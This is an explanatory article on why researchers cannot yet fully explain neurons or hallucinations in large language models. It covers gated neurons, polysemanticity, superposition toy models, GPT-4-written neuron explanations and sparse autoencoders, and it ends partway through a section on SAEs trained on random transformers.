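# Why AI labs cannot yet fully explain neurons or hallucinations in large language models, and the tools they are building to do so

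## What would count as explaining a neuron or a hallucination?

A large language model is a program that continues text by taking a sequence of tokens, which are words and word fragments, and computing a probability for every token that could come next. The computation uses billions of numbers, called weights, that no engineer chose. Training starts with random weights and, over trillions of guesses at the next token, adjusts them to make the right token slightly more likely, as Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* describes. The trained model writes fluently but sometimes makes false statements, which engineers call hallucinations.

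Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out how a model's trained numbers produce its behaviour. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes the approach as breaking a network into components that are easier to understand than the whole. The most obvious component is the neuron, and researchers disagree about whether they can explain it. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the startup Goodfire, argued that most neurons in modern models have one main meaning. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objected that Cammarata had defined "one meaning" too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. They disagree partly about which standard to use, and that depends on what a neuron is and what it does inside the model.

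### The path of one token

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which stack many layers of the same form. After the unfinished sentence "The secretary near the cars", the next word should be "has", not "have", and the model has to compute this at the position of the last token, "cars".

It begins by looking up a vector for "cars" in a table. In Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, this vector is a list of 5,120 numbers. It is the starting value of the token's residual stream, a running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. Every other token in the sentence has its own residual stream.

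Each layer has two blocks. The attention block compares the vector at "cars" with the vectors at earlier positions and adds a weighted mixture of information from them. Attention is the only part of a transformer that moves information between positions, so whatever marks the subject as singular has to reach "cars" this way. Then the feed-forward block, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), reads the vector at "cars" alone and adds another vector to it. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write this as a running sum:

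stream after the layer = stream before the layer + attention output + MLP output

No layer erases anything. To remove an entry, a later layer has to add its opposite.

After the last layer, the model converts the stream at "cars" into one score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The difference between two logits sets the odds between their tokens, so if "has" scores 2 points above "have", the model gives it about 7.4 times the probability. The program then picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again, following the same steps whether the result is a correct date or a false one.

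### Neurons and their poles

A neuron is one hidden unit inside an MLP layer. Llama 3, Qwen3 and many other recent models use a gated form of MLP, as *Training-free Truthfulness Detection via Sparse MLP Value Vectors* (2025) notes, and a gated neuron consists of three fixed vectors. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) names them the gate vector, the input vector and the output vector. Write them g, u and d, and write x for the residual stream at one token, after a rescaling step. Then

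activation = act(g·x) × (u·x)

contribution = activation × d

The dot in g·x means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products. The result measures how far x points along g. The function "act" is a soft switch. In Qwen3 it is SiLU, which leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly zero. The neuron affects the model only by adding its contribution to the residual stream.

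For example, if g·x = 3 and u·x = 2, the switch gives about 2.86 and the activation is about 5.7. If u·x is −2 instead, the activation is about −5.7, and the neuron subtracts the vector it added before. If g·x is −3 and u·x is 2, the gate is nearly shut and the activation is only about −0.28. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports measurements of real neurons that show this pattern. Activations cluster sharply at zero, with long tails in both directions, and the large values of either sign occur where the gate is open.

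A gated neuron can therefore do two different jobs, one when its activation is strongly positive and one when it is strongly negative. These two cases are its poles, and each needs its own description. For example, a neuron might add d after plural subjects and subtract it after singular ones.

The size of an activation means little by itself. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) shows that multiplying a neuron's activation by any nonzero constant c, by multiplying u by c, and dividing its output vector by c leaves the model's computation unchanged. An activation of 5.7 in one neuron is therefore not "stronger" than 0.57 in another unless one also looks at their output vectors. Since c can be −1, which pole counts as positive is also a convention.

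The number of neurons in a model is its number of layers times the number of hidden units in each layer's MLP. OpenAI's GPT-2 XL (2019) has 48 layers of 6,400 units, or 307,200 neurons, and Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives the same figure. These neurons are an older, ungated kind whose activation can be large and positive but never falls below about −0.17, so in practice each has one pole to describe. For Qwen3-32B, a configuration file for a model with the same architecture, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, lists 64 layers of 25,600 units. That makes 1,638,400 neurons with two poles each, or 3,276,800 poles. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) counts neurons the same way for six open models, and its figures for the largest, Mistral-Large-Instruct-2407, come to 2,523,136.

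### Why the weights alone do not explain the model

Qwen has put all 65.5 gigabytes of Qwen3-32B online under an open licence. Anyone with the hardware can read every weight, record every activation on any prompt and change any of these numbers to see what happens. Anthropic writes in its summary of *Towards Monosemanticity* that researchers know exactly what simple arithmetic each neuron does, but do not know why all this arithmetic results in the behaviour they see.

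To interpret one neuron from its weights, an engineer would already need to understand much of the rest of the network. In Qwen3-32B, the vectors g, u and d in the neuron's formula have 5,120 entries each, so 15,360 numbers specify the neuron completely. (Over all neurons this comes to about 25 billion numbers, more than three quarters of the model.) The gate vector g gives the direction in the residual stream that opens the gate, but which text puts the stream in that direction depends on how all the earlier layers process the prompt. The output vector d gives what the neuron adds to the stream, and the effect of that addition depends on how the later layers use it.

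Researchers also cannot run a model on every possible prompt. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^50 different prompts of ten tokens. An explanation should also cover the prompts that nobody has run, which a recording cannot do. Quanta Magazine compares the available data to a perfect map of a brain with an electrode on every neuron, but adds that the data is still of little use for predicting the response to a new prompt.

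The weights may still be open to analysis. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a 29-author review, describes a small transformer that had learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. The network used a method based on Fourier transforms, which represent numbers as waves, rather than adding and carrying as a person would. Researchers recognised this method only in retrospect. They had every weight from the start but lacked a description that made sense of them. Finding such descriptions is harder in a language model, partly because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. This may be because the model represents more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition.

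### What the word hallucination covers

A hallucination is a plausible statement by a model that is false or that the model's sources do not support. Being false and being unsupported are different failures.

If asked when a minor nineteenth-century botanist was born, a model with no access to documents may answer "14 March 1871" when no record gives that date. This is an invented fact, judged against the world. A model summarizing a rental contract may instead depart from the supplied text, for example by changing a 30-day notice period to 60 days. This kind of error is judged against the document, so even a true statement can count as a hallucination. A summary that correctly names the landlord's home town is unfaithful if the contract never mentions it.

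Reasoning errors can also be plausible and false, but they need a different kind of explanation. If a model multiplies 17 by 24 and gets 418 instead of 408, it had everything it needed in the question but got a step of the calculation wrong. An engineer would look for that step, whereas explaining the botanist's birthday requires finding out why the model gave any date at all and where that date came from. The two kinds of error can overlap in practice, since a long chain of reasoning can include an invented fact and then proceed from it without a mistake.

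### Four standards for explaining a neuron

Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decision-making by what one can do with it: use knowledge of the mechanisms to predict behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach other practical goals such as better control. They break the work into decomposing the network, describing the parts and validating the descriptions. A description can survive validation to very different degrees, and it helps to separate four standards, from the easiest to the hardest:

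  1. Description: say what kind of text activates the unit.

  2. Prediction: use that description to forecast the unit's activity on text that nobody consulted when writing it.

  3. Intervention: change the unit and show what it causes.

  4. Coverage: show that the account leaves out nothing important.

To describe a neuron, people usually start by listing the passages on which it fires most strongly, then look for what those passages have in common. Cammarata's essay, quoted at length in *I Can See Everything* by the blogger thezvi, gives the example of a neuron that detects the letters "iy". That description fits the obvious cases, but the same neuron also came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

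A prediction test would have exposed the gap. In this test, a person or a second language model reads the description and a new passage and guesses the activation at every token, and researchers compare the guesses with the recorded values. A guesser given the description "fires on iy" would miss the activation on "do it yourself" and would expect one on "Riyadh", perhaps wrongly. Lists of top examples cannot reveal either error because they contain only cases where the neuron fired strongly. Those cases are a tiny and unusual part of the neuron's behavior, since activations cluster sharply at zero. The neuron also needs two such lists, one for each pole.

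Predicting perfectly when a neuron fires doesn't show what the neuron is for. A neuron might fire on every French sentence while the later layers get their information about the language from somewhere else. Sharkey and colleagues therefore treat explaining what activates a component and explaining its downstream effects as separate problems. Researchers have to intervene on the component to explain its effects.

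### Ablation, patching and steering

Ablation means switching a unit off, or fixing it at a neutral value, to see what changes. If a neuron seems to detect singular subjects, researchers can fix its activation, run "The secretary near the cars" again, and see whether the lead of "has" over "have" shrinks. Zero is the simplest neutral value, but for a neuron whose activation is normally around 2, zero is unusual and may itself disrupt the model's processing. Arora and colleagues mostly use the unit's average over a dataset instead, and point out that zeros can push the model outside the range of its normal activations.

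An ablation that doesn't change a model's behaviour is hard to interpret, because the removed unit may have been producing that behaviour until then. Quanta Magazine reports that models can contain many independent clusters of components that do the same thing, and that after researchers switch off one part, others sometimes change their behaviour and take over its function.

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another. The subject-verb test that Arora and colleagues use pairs prompts such as "The parents", which should lead to "are", and "The parent", which should lead to "is". An engineer can run both, copy one neuron's activation from the plural run into the singular run, and measure the difference between the logits of "is" and "are". If the lead of "is" shrinks or reverses, the neuron carries information about grammatical number. Because the two prompts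 differ in only one respect, the result is more specific than that of an ablation. But Quanta Magazine reports that researchers who used patching to locate where a model stores a fact could sometimes change the model's knowledge of that fact by editing a different place.

Steering adds or scales an internal direction or unit to change a model's behaviour. Arora and colleagues studied two-step questions, such as naming the capital of the state that contains Dallas, which requires going from city to state and then from state to capital. In Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, they found small sets of neurons that encode single steps, such as city to state, and could change the answer by steering them. Such evidence is useful but weaker than it looks, because pushing a direction hard enough may produce a behaviour that the model normally produces by some other route. Ablation or patching is therefore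 needed to show what a unit ordinarily does, rather than only what it can do.

### Showing that nothing is missing

Coverage is the hardest standard, because it is a claim about all the parts that the explanation does not mention. There is a way of putting a number on it for a limited task. Researchers pick a circuit, meaning a small set of units that supposedly does the work, and a score m, such as the lead of the right verb over the wrong one. Then they run the model in four conditions: intact, with everything ablated, with everything ablated except the circuit, and with only the circuit ablated. Arora and colleagues, following earlier work, compute two ratios:

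faithfulness = (m with only the circuit working − m with everything ablated) / (m intact − m with everything ablated)

completeness = (m with only the circuit ablated − m with everything ablated) / (m intact − m with everything ablated)

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, confusingly, a completeness of 0. Suppose the right verb leads by 4 points in the intact model and by 0 with everything ablated. If the circuit alone restores a lead of 3.6, its faithfulness is 0.9. If the lead is still 0.8 in the model without the circuit, the circuit's completeness is 0.2, which means the explanation has missed other units that also carry the number of the subject. Researchers need both ratios because a circuit can be enough for the task and still be one of several that can do it, which is the same duplication that makes ablation results hard to interpret.

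Such scores hold only for the data used to compute them, which here are four simple sentence patterns, with 300 pairs per pattern for finding the circuit and 40 for testing it. Nobody has a comparable score for one neuron over everything a model might ever read. Nanda argues in the Hindustan Times article that researchers may make sense of some of what a neuron does, but that it will be hard to guarantee a complete picture. His joking example is a neuron for pointed objects that is harmless alone but forms part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. The underlying problem is real, because the number of combinations grows far faster than anyone's ability to test them.

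How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. An engineer repairing verb agreement can accept a completeness of 0.2, but someone certifying that a model will never do a certain thing needs a more complete explanation.

### The same standards for one invented answer

The answer "14 March 1871" in the botanist example needs two explanations: why the model gave a date instead of abstaining (saying that it did not know), and why it gave this particular date. Work on one may not help explain the other.

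At the level of description, the engineer reports what tends to accompany invented answers. The engineer might report, for example, that the model invents dates mostly for people whose names were rare in its training data. At the level of prediction, the engineer must be able to tell which new questions will get invented answers. A common tool for this is the linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations. Researchers might take 10,000 questions, record the residual stream at the last token of each, and mark whether the model's answer was right or wrong. They then fit a weighted sum of the 5,120 numbers in each recording so that it is higher before wrong answers than before right ones. The probe can then score a new question before the model starts to answer.

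Researchers usually grade such detectors by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. Suppose a detector gives three invented answers scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and four correct answers scores of 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The invented answer scores higher in ten of the twelve possible pairs of an invented and a correct answer, so the AUROC is 10/12, or about 0.83.

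A detector with this score may be less useful in practice than it sounds, because AUROC doesn't account for how rare made-up answers are. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers are made up, and a detector catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 20% of the rest. It would flag 230 answers, 190 of them wrongly.

A good probe also doesn't explain why the model invented an answer. Sharkey and colleagues stress that probes detect correlations, not causes. If most of the wrong answers in the 10,000 questions were about dates, the probe may have learned only to recognise questions about dates. To test for a cause, the engineer has to intervene by ablating a suspect unit, or patching in its activation from a question about a famous botanist, and see whether the model now abstains or changes its answer. The engineer also needs a control, such as a question about Charles Darwin, because a change that makes the model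 abstain on both Darwin and the obscure botanist has only made it more likely to abstain in general. With the rental contract, the engineer can intervene without access to the model's interior by changing 30 days to 45 in the supplied text and checking whether the summary changes to match.

Coverage for a single answer would mean that the identified parts produce "14 March 1871" on their own and that the model no longer gives that date without them. The explanation would also have to account for both why the model answered at all and why it gave that date. This is a smaller task than coverage for a neuron, because it concerns one prompt rather than all possible ones. But the explanation may not apply to the next invented answer, which may have come about differently. It also takes the trained weights as given, so it does not explain why training leaves a model inclined to supply a date when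 it could abstain. Much of that explanation is statistical.

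## Why did researchers conclude that single neurons could not be read?

The doubts began with InceptionV1, a network that Google researchers built in 2014 to sort photographs into a thousand categories. A team at OpenAI spent thousands of hours studying its neurons one at a time, and *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) reported that the typical neuron was understandable. Some neurons detected curves at a particular angle, and others detected dog heads facing either way. But one neuron, labelled 4e:55, responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs.

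Olah and colleagues used feature visualization to check whether neuron 4e:55 detected a visual property that cats and cars share, such as a pair of bright round shapes. This method adjusts an image's pixels until a chosen neuron fires as strongly as possible, so the resulting picture shows what makes the neuron fire. The pictures for 4e:55 contained cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, but no sign of a common shape. The team concluded that the neuron was polysemantic.

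That is good evidence of what activates the neuron but weaker evidence that the neuron has several meanings, because a person has to judge that the pictured things are unrelated, and researchers revisited that judgement in 2026. The essay also states that networks often contain such neurons but gives no count.

Even a few neurons with several meanings would be a nuisance, because the team wanted to work out the network's algorithms from the connections between neurons. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relationships, which nobody can examine one by one.

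In the same network, researchers found a clue to how such neurons arise. One of its middle layers has a neuron that detects cars by looking for windows above wheels. The next layer spreads the car signal over several neurons that mostly detect dogs, rather than keeping a dedicated car detector. Confusion between cars and dogs can't explain this, since the earlier layer already distinguished them. Olah and colleagues called this superposition and suggested that it lets the network use fewer neurons. Cars and dogs seldom appear at the same place in a photograph, so a later layer can usually still separate the two signals.

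### One neuron, three meanings

A year later, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues at Google found a different problem in a language model (*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, 2021). They studied BERT, a 2018 Google model that turns a sentence into a vector of 768 numbers. They picked one of these numbers, which they called neuron 221, and looked for the sentences that made it largest.

Among 164,246 questions from the website Quora, the sentences that activated neuron 221 most strongly asked about the meaning of songs, such as "Mad World" by Tears for Fears. This suggested that the neuron detects questions about song titles. But the top sentences from Wikipedia described events on particular dates, such as a pilot ramming a German bomber in September 1940, and those from a collection of novels described characters taking documents, business cards and walkie-talkies out of cases and pockets.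 Each list looked consistent but suggested a different explanation of the neuron.

The researchers then had annotators look for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Both annotators found a pattern in the top sentences of 20 out of 25 neurons, but in only 4 of 29 sets of random sentences, so the annotators were not just imagining patterns. Across the four datasets, though, a neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average.

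Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute most of the illusion to how BERT arranges sentences in its vector space. Sentences from each source occupy their own region, and a simple classifier can tell the sources apart. The ten Quora questions that score highest in a given direction therefore come from one edge of the Quora region, where neighbouring sentences resemble each other anyway. A reader sees the resemblance and attributes it to the neuron. Some of the patterns also depended on the reader, as one annotator found patterns almost three times as often as another.

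Random directions in the space produced the illusion just as often as neurons did, with patterns for 27 out of 33. The study provides limited evidence about neurons in the sense used so far, because its "neurons" are coordinates of BERT's final output vector, not hidden units of an MLP. It provides more evidence about the method of explaining a unit from its top examples, which researchers also use on MLP neurons. A direction may still have a stable meaning, since for some coordinates, a particular word became steadily more or less frequent along the coordinate in all four datasets.

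### Why a network might mix its features

By 2022 researchers had found neurons they could not explain, but had not demonstrated why a network would have them. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) said that neurons in large language models rarely seemed to match one clean feature. To explain this, it proposed the superposition hypothesis, which treats a feature as a direction in the space of activations. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to each other, but for vastly more that are almost at right angles. A network could use those to store extra features, but they would interfere somewhat, so that when one feature is active, others seem slightly active too.

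To find out whether training really produces such an arrangement, they built a network small enough to understand completely. It receives a list x of feature values, squeezes the list into fewer numbers and tries to restore it:

h = Wx

x' = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here h is the short list of hidden numbers and x' is the reconstruction. Each column of the matrix W is the direction that stores one feature. The entries of WᵀW are the dot products between these directions, so they measure how much the features overlap. The bias b shifts each output up or down, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the squared difference between x and x', with more weight on the more important features.

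Suppose there are three equally important features and two hidden numbers. One solution is to give each feature a direction of length 1, with the three directions 120 degrees apart. The dot product of a direction with itself is then 1, and its dot product with either of the others is −0.5. Let the bias be zero and an active feature have the value 1.

| Active features | Before ReLU | After ReLU | Squared error |
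|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 | 0 |
| First and second | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 |
| All three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 3 |

The model recovers a single active feature exactly, because all the interference is negative and ReLU removes it. When two features are active at once, it recovers each at half its value.

How much this matters depends on how often features are active together. If each is active with probability 0.01, independently of the others, exactly two are active with probability 3 × 0.01² × 0.99, or about 0.0003. Multiplying by the error of 0.5 gives an average error of about 0.00015, and the case of three active features adds almost nothing. The alternative is to give two features a hidden number each and drop the third. The error is then 1 whenever the third feature is active, or 0.01 on average, about 66 times as much.

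The advantage disappears when features are common. With zero bias, the two solutions are equally good when each feature is active about 46% of the time. If all three are always active, the triangle gives an error of 3, while dropping a feature gives an error of 1. Elhage and colleagues saw the same change in networks trained on five features of unequal importance with two hidden numbers. When the features were always active, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and ignored the rest. When they were rarely active, it stored more of them in directions that overlapped. Five equally important, rarely active features formed a regular pentagon.

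The triangle also shows that each of the network's two hidden numbers, read alone, mixes features. If the first feature's direction points straight up, the vertical coordinate is 1 for the first feature and −0.5 for each of the others. The horizontal coordinate is 0 for the first feature, 0.87 for the second and −0.87 for the third. Turning the triangle changes these values, but each coordinate always responds to at least two of the three stored features.

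### From hidden numbers to neurons

These two hidden numbers are not quite neurons, because their axes are not special. Rotating the whole triangle would leave WᵀW, and thus every output of the network, unchanged. Elhage and colleagues say that such a space has no privileged basis. The residual stream of a transformer is another example. In an MLP layer, by contrast, the activation function acts on each hidden unit separately, which makes the units' axes special and makes features more likely to line up with them.

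They therefore trained a second version that also had a ReLU on the hidden units, using ten features and five units. When features were common, units tended to represent one feature each. As features became rarer, more units represented several, and both kinds of unit could exist in the same network. This version is closer to a real MLP layer, but the hidden ReLU does nothing useful in this task, and training produces weights that avoid its effect where possible. They then trained a third version to compute the absolute value of each feature, which needs the ReLU, and it could still do so with features in superposition.

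The toy models prove that ordinary training can produce superposition, but not that it has done so in a language model, where nobody has a list of the true features to compare with. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear which of their results carry over to real networks.

Researchers can observe polysemanticity by running the model, and superposition is a proposed cause of it. *Zoom In* linked the two in 2020, but either can occur without the other. A layer with three units can represent three features without superposition, yet if the features lie at an angle to the units' axes, every unit will respond to more than one feature. Superposition can also occur in the residual stream, which has no neurons. A year after the toy models, *Towards Monosemanticity* still called superposition a hypothesis and one potential cause of polysemanticity.

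Evidence from real language models was mixed. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee and colleagues (2023) trained probes to detect more than 100 features in seven models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, limiting each probe to a few neurons. In early layers, they found many features spread over combinations of neurons, as the superposition hypothesis predicts. In middle layers, they found neurons that seemed dedicated to a single higher-level property of the context, such as whether the text is in French. If this is right, how readable a neuron is depends partly on its layer.

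### GPT-4 explains 307,200 neurons

All these studies had looked at selected neurons or small networks. In May 2023 OpenAI tried to explain every MLP neuron in GPT-2 XL, using its newer model GPT-4 to do the reading. Cammarata, a co-author of *Zoom In*, had the initial idea. The procedure in Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, has three steps:

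  1. Explain: GPT-4 sees passages on which the neuron fires strongly, with the activation at each token, and writes a short description.

  2. Simulate: GPT-4 sees only the description and some passages, and guesses the neuron's activation at each token.

  3. Score: a program computes the correlation between the guessed and the real activations.

*The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (2023) reports that the first step used 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens each, and that GPT-4 received the five with the highest activations. The method automates the prediction standard described in the previous section.

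A score of 1 means the guesses rise and fall exactly with the real activations, and 0 means they are unrelated. The share of the variance that an explanation captures is the square of its score, so a score of about 0.7 captures half. Bills and colleagues found that 5,203 neurons, or 1.7% of the total, reached that level. *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024) reports an average score of only 0.15, with lower scores in deeper layers. OpenAI's summary of the work adds that the technique works poorly for larger models and that most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting.

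These numbers did a lot to make single neurons seem impossible to read, but a low score can have at least three causes. The neuron may have no short description, or it may have one that GPT-4 failed to find. The description may also be right but the simulation poor, since GPT-4 has to turn a phrase into a number for every token. Human explanations scored better than GPT-4's but still low, which makes it less likely that GPT-4's failure to find good descriptions is the only cause. OpenAI also points out that a neuron could represent a single concept for which people have no word. Such a neuron would count as unexplained in a test of short English descriptions.

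Part of the failure in 2023 also came from asking for one phrase to describe neurons that have several meanings. *NeuronScope* (2026) splits a neuron's activity into separate meanings, describes each and revises the descriptions after comparing them with the activations. Its explanations match the activations significantly better than those of methods that write a single explanation in one pass, which also confirms that many neurons have several meanings.

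The score also depends on the test passages. Neurons fire rarely, so random text may contain almost no activity to predict. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) explains that OpenAI therefore also scored explanations on a mixture of top-activating and random passages. The mixed scores are higher, but half of the test passages are then of the same kind that GPT-4 used to write the explanation.

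### Testing the best explanations

Even the explanations that scored highly were often wrong. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) used new sentences to test 300 of the explanations that had scored at least 0.8. The neurons fired on 64% of the words that fitted their explanations, and the explanations covered only 50% of the words on which the neurons fired. One neuron that GPT-4 had linked to color words did not fire on "magenta".

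Huang and colleagues show with an example how a bad explanation can get a high score. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" and its explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". The explanation is wrong half of the time, but the score comes from only ten passages, five top-activating and five random. If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random passages exposes the mistake is about 0.5%. Across the 300 neurons, OpenAI's score barely correlated with the accuracy that Huang and colleagues measured (−0.1). However, all 300 had high scores, and correlations within such a narrow range tend to be weak. Their test is also strict in that it counts any activation above zero as firing.

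Huang and colleagues also used activation patching to test whether the neurons did what their explanations suggested. GPT-2 XL can complete "The year after Y is" with the right year, so patching a neuron that represents the year should change the answer to match. They found no evidence that the neurons had such effects.

This would be a serious result for anyone who wanted to edit a model one neuron at a time. It is less damaging to the explanations themselves, since a model that spreads the year over twenty neurons would fail the test even if all twenty descriptions were correct. OpenAI had tried to measure effects too. In its ablation scoring, researchers replace a neuron's real activations with GPT-4's guesses and see how much the model's predictions change:

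ablation score = 1 − (change when using the guesses) / (change when using the neuron's average)

An explanation scores 1 if the model's predictions stay the same, and 0 if the guesses do no better than the average. Atkinson and Feucht report that this was too expensive to use widely, so the study relied mostly on correlations, which OpenAI found to be a reasonable substitute. But correlations can't show what a neuron does when it fires. In OpenAI's example, a neuron that fires on full stops could signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it could help to count sentences.

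Another OpenAI experiment suggested that directions that combine several neurons might be easier to explain than single neurons. The researchers started from random directions in one layer, then repeatedly had GPT-4 explain each direction and adjusted the direction to fit the explanation better. According to Atkinson and Feucht, the resulting directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for the neurons of that layer, and better than roughly 98.5% of all the neurons. The comparison favours the directions because the researchers adjusted them to score well but did not adjust the neurons. It also does not show that the model uses these directions. Still, interpreters should look for such directions if the superposition hypothesis is right, and by the end of 2023 researchers were training sparse autoencoders, which are second networks that search for thousands of them.

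## Do features learned by a second network explain more than neurons do?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites each activation of a language model as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers hope these directions are the features that single neurons mix together, which would make each one easier to describe than a neuron. SAE features tend to look more readable than neurons, but tests since 2025 have cast doubt on how much the features explain.

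### How a sparse autoencoder works

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, define an SAE by two formulas. In slightly simpler notation, with x for the activation, they are

f = σ(Ex + b)

x̂ = Df + c

The first formula, the encoder, computes one number for each direction in the dictionary, and the function σ sets most of these numbers to zero. The resulting list is the sparse code f. In the JumpReLU version of σ, which Google DeepMind uses, each direction has its own threshold. The function sets any number below its threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged.

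The second formula is the decoder. The columns of the matrix D are the dictionary's directions. The decoder multiplies each direction by its number in the code and adds up the results, which gives the reconstruction x̂. Training adjusts both halves to reduce

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of nonzero entries in f)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error and the second is the sparsity penalty. The constant λ sets how much extra error is acceptable if the SAE uses one fewer feature. Researchers do not specify which features the SAE should learn.

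For example, take an activation with only three entries, (3, 4, 0.5), and a dictionary of four directions. "French" is (1, 0, 0), "legal text" is (0, 1, 0), "question" is (0, 0, 1), and "French legal text" is (0.6, 0.8, 0). Let λ be 0.5 and c be zero. Several codes reconstruct the activation well:

| Code | Active features | Squared error | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × French + 4 × legal text + 0.5 × question | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
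| 5 × French legal text + 0.5 × question | 2 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 5 × French legal text | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The code with a single feature has the lowest loss, so training favours it. This code merges "French" and "legal text" into one feature and drops the faint "question" signal. If λ were below 0.25, keeping that signal would lower the loss.

The encoder has to find this code in one step. For "French legal text" it can use the direction itself, which gives 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5 and passes a threshold of 4. For "French" it can use (1, −1, 0), which gives 3 on French text that is not legal but −1 here, which the encoder sets to zero. The encoder can therefore detect a feature with a different vector from the one the decoder uses to write it. Real SAEs work the same way with far more directions. The dictionaries in Gemma Scope 2 have from about 16,000 to a million, with training targets of 10 to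 150 active at a time.

### Labels, steering and the first large dictionaries

Researchers label SAE features much as OpenAI labelled neurons, by having a language model describe the passages that activate them. SAE features have usually been easier to interpret than neurons. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) cites a 2025 comparison by Fereidouni and colleagues, which found that SAE features came closer than neurons to having a single meaning each, though Arora and colleagues have since found that neurons are about as sparse as SAE features.

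To steer with a feature, an engineer fixes its entry in the code at a chosen value α and decodes again. Jørgensen and Hansen also add back the reconstruction error, x − x̂, so that the intervention changes nothing else. If the feature's old value was f₁ and its direction is d₁, everything else cancels and the result is

new x = x + (α − f₁) × d₁

In the example, the code had dropped "question", so its old value was 0. Setting it to 6 changes only the third entry, so (3, 4, 0.5) becomes (3, 4, 6.5).

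Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) split the 512 neurons of a one-layer model into more than 4,000 features. In 2024 the company trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on its commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet, and OpenAI trained one with 16 million on GPT-4. When Anthropic amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, Claude brought up the bridge in answers to unrelated questions. These results showed that the method works on commercial models and that at least some features affect behaviour, but not that the SAEs had found every feature or that another training run would have found the same ones.

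### What the dictionary leaves out or distorts

The features explain only the reconstruction, so whatever part of the original activation is left in the error stays unexplained. Researchers can measure how much this matters by running the language model on the reconstructions. When OpenAI did this with its 16-million-feature SAE, GPT-4 performed like a model trained with roughly a tenth of the computation. A smaller λ would reduce the error, but more features would be active on every token, making each activation harder to read. By the coverage standard, features do worse than neurons, because the contributions of an MLP layer's neurons add up exactly to the layer's output.

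The sparsity penalty also distorts the features the SAE does find. A larger dictionary has room for more combinations like "French legal text", so a general feature can split into several narrower ones, such as French recipes and French poetry. *Towards Monosemanticity* called this feature splitting. The number of features a model seems to have therefore depends partly on the dictionary size the researchers chose.

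Absorption occurs when a narrow feature fires in place of a general one. In the example, "French" stays at zero on French legal text because "French legal text" fires instead. Someone who had read only the label "French" would expect that feature to fire there. As with neurons, the top-activating passages would not reveal the problem. In an online exchange with Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, a member of Google DeepMind's team listed absorption among several reasons for personally losing confidence in SAEs. The other reasons included missing features and low sensitivity, which means that features often fail to fire where their labels fit.

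Dictionaries also differ between training runs. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained on the same data learn different features. Jørgensen and Hansen cite this work and conclude that no dictionary is guaranteed to be exhaustive. McDougall and colleagues released extra SAEs with different random seeds for some configurations, which lets others compare runs. If a feature appears in one run but not in the next, an engineer cannot easily tell whether the second SAE missed it or the first SAE's feature is an artifact of training. Neurons don't raise this question because they are parts of the model itself, though they may be hard to describe.

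### Readable features in random networks

A feature can be easy to interpret without reflecting anything the model learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* by training SAEs on transformers with random weights. They compared trained models from Pythia, an open model family, with three random versions of each, at sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The first version was the model before training. The second replaced every weight with a random number, keeping the mean and variance of the trained weights. The third did the same but kept the trained word vectors.

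As a control, they also ran the trained model on noise. Each token got a new random vector every time it appeared, so a label could be right only by luck.

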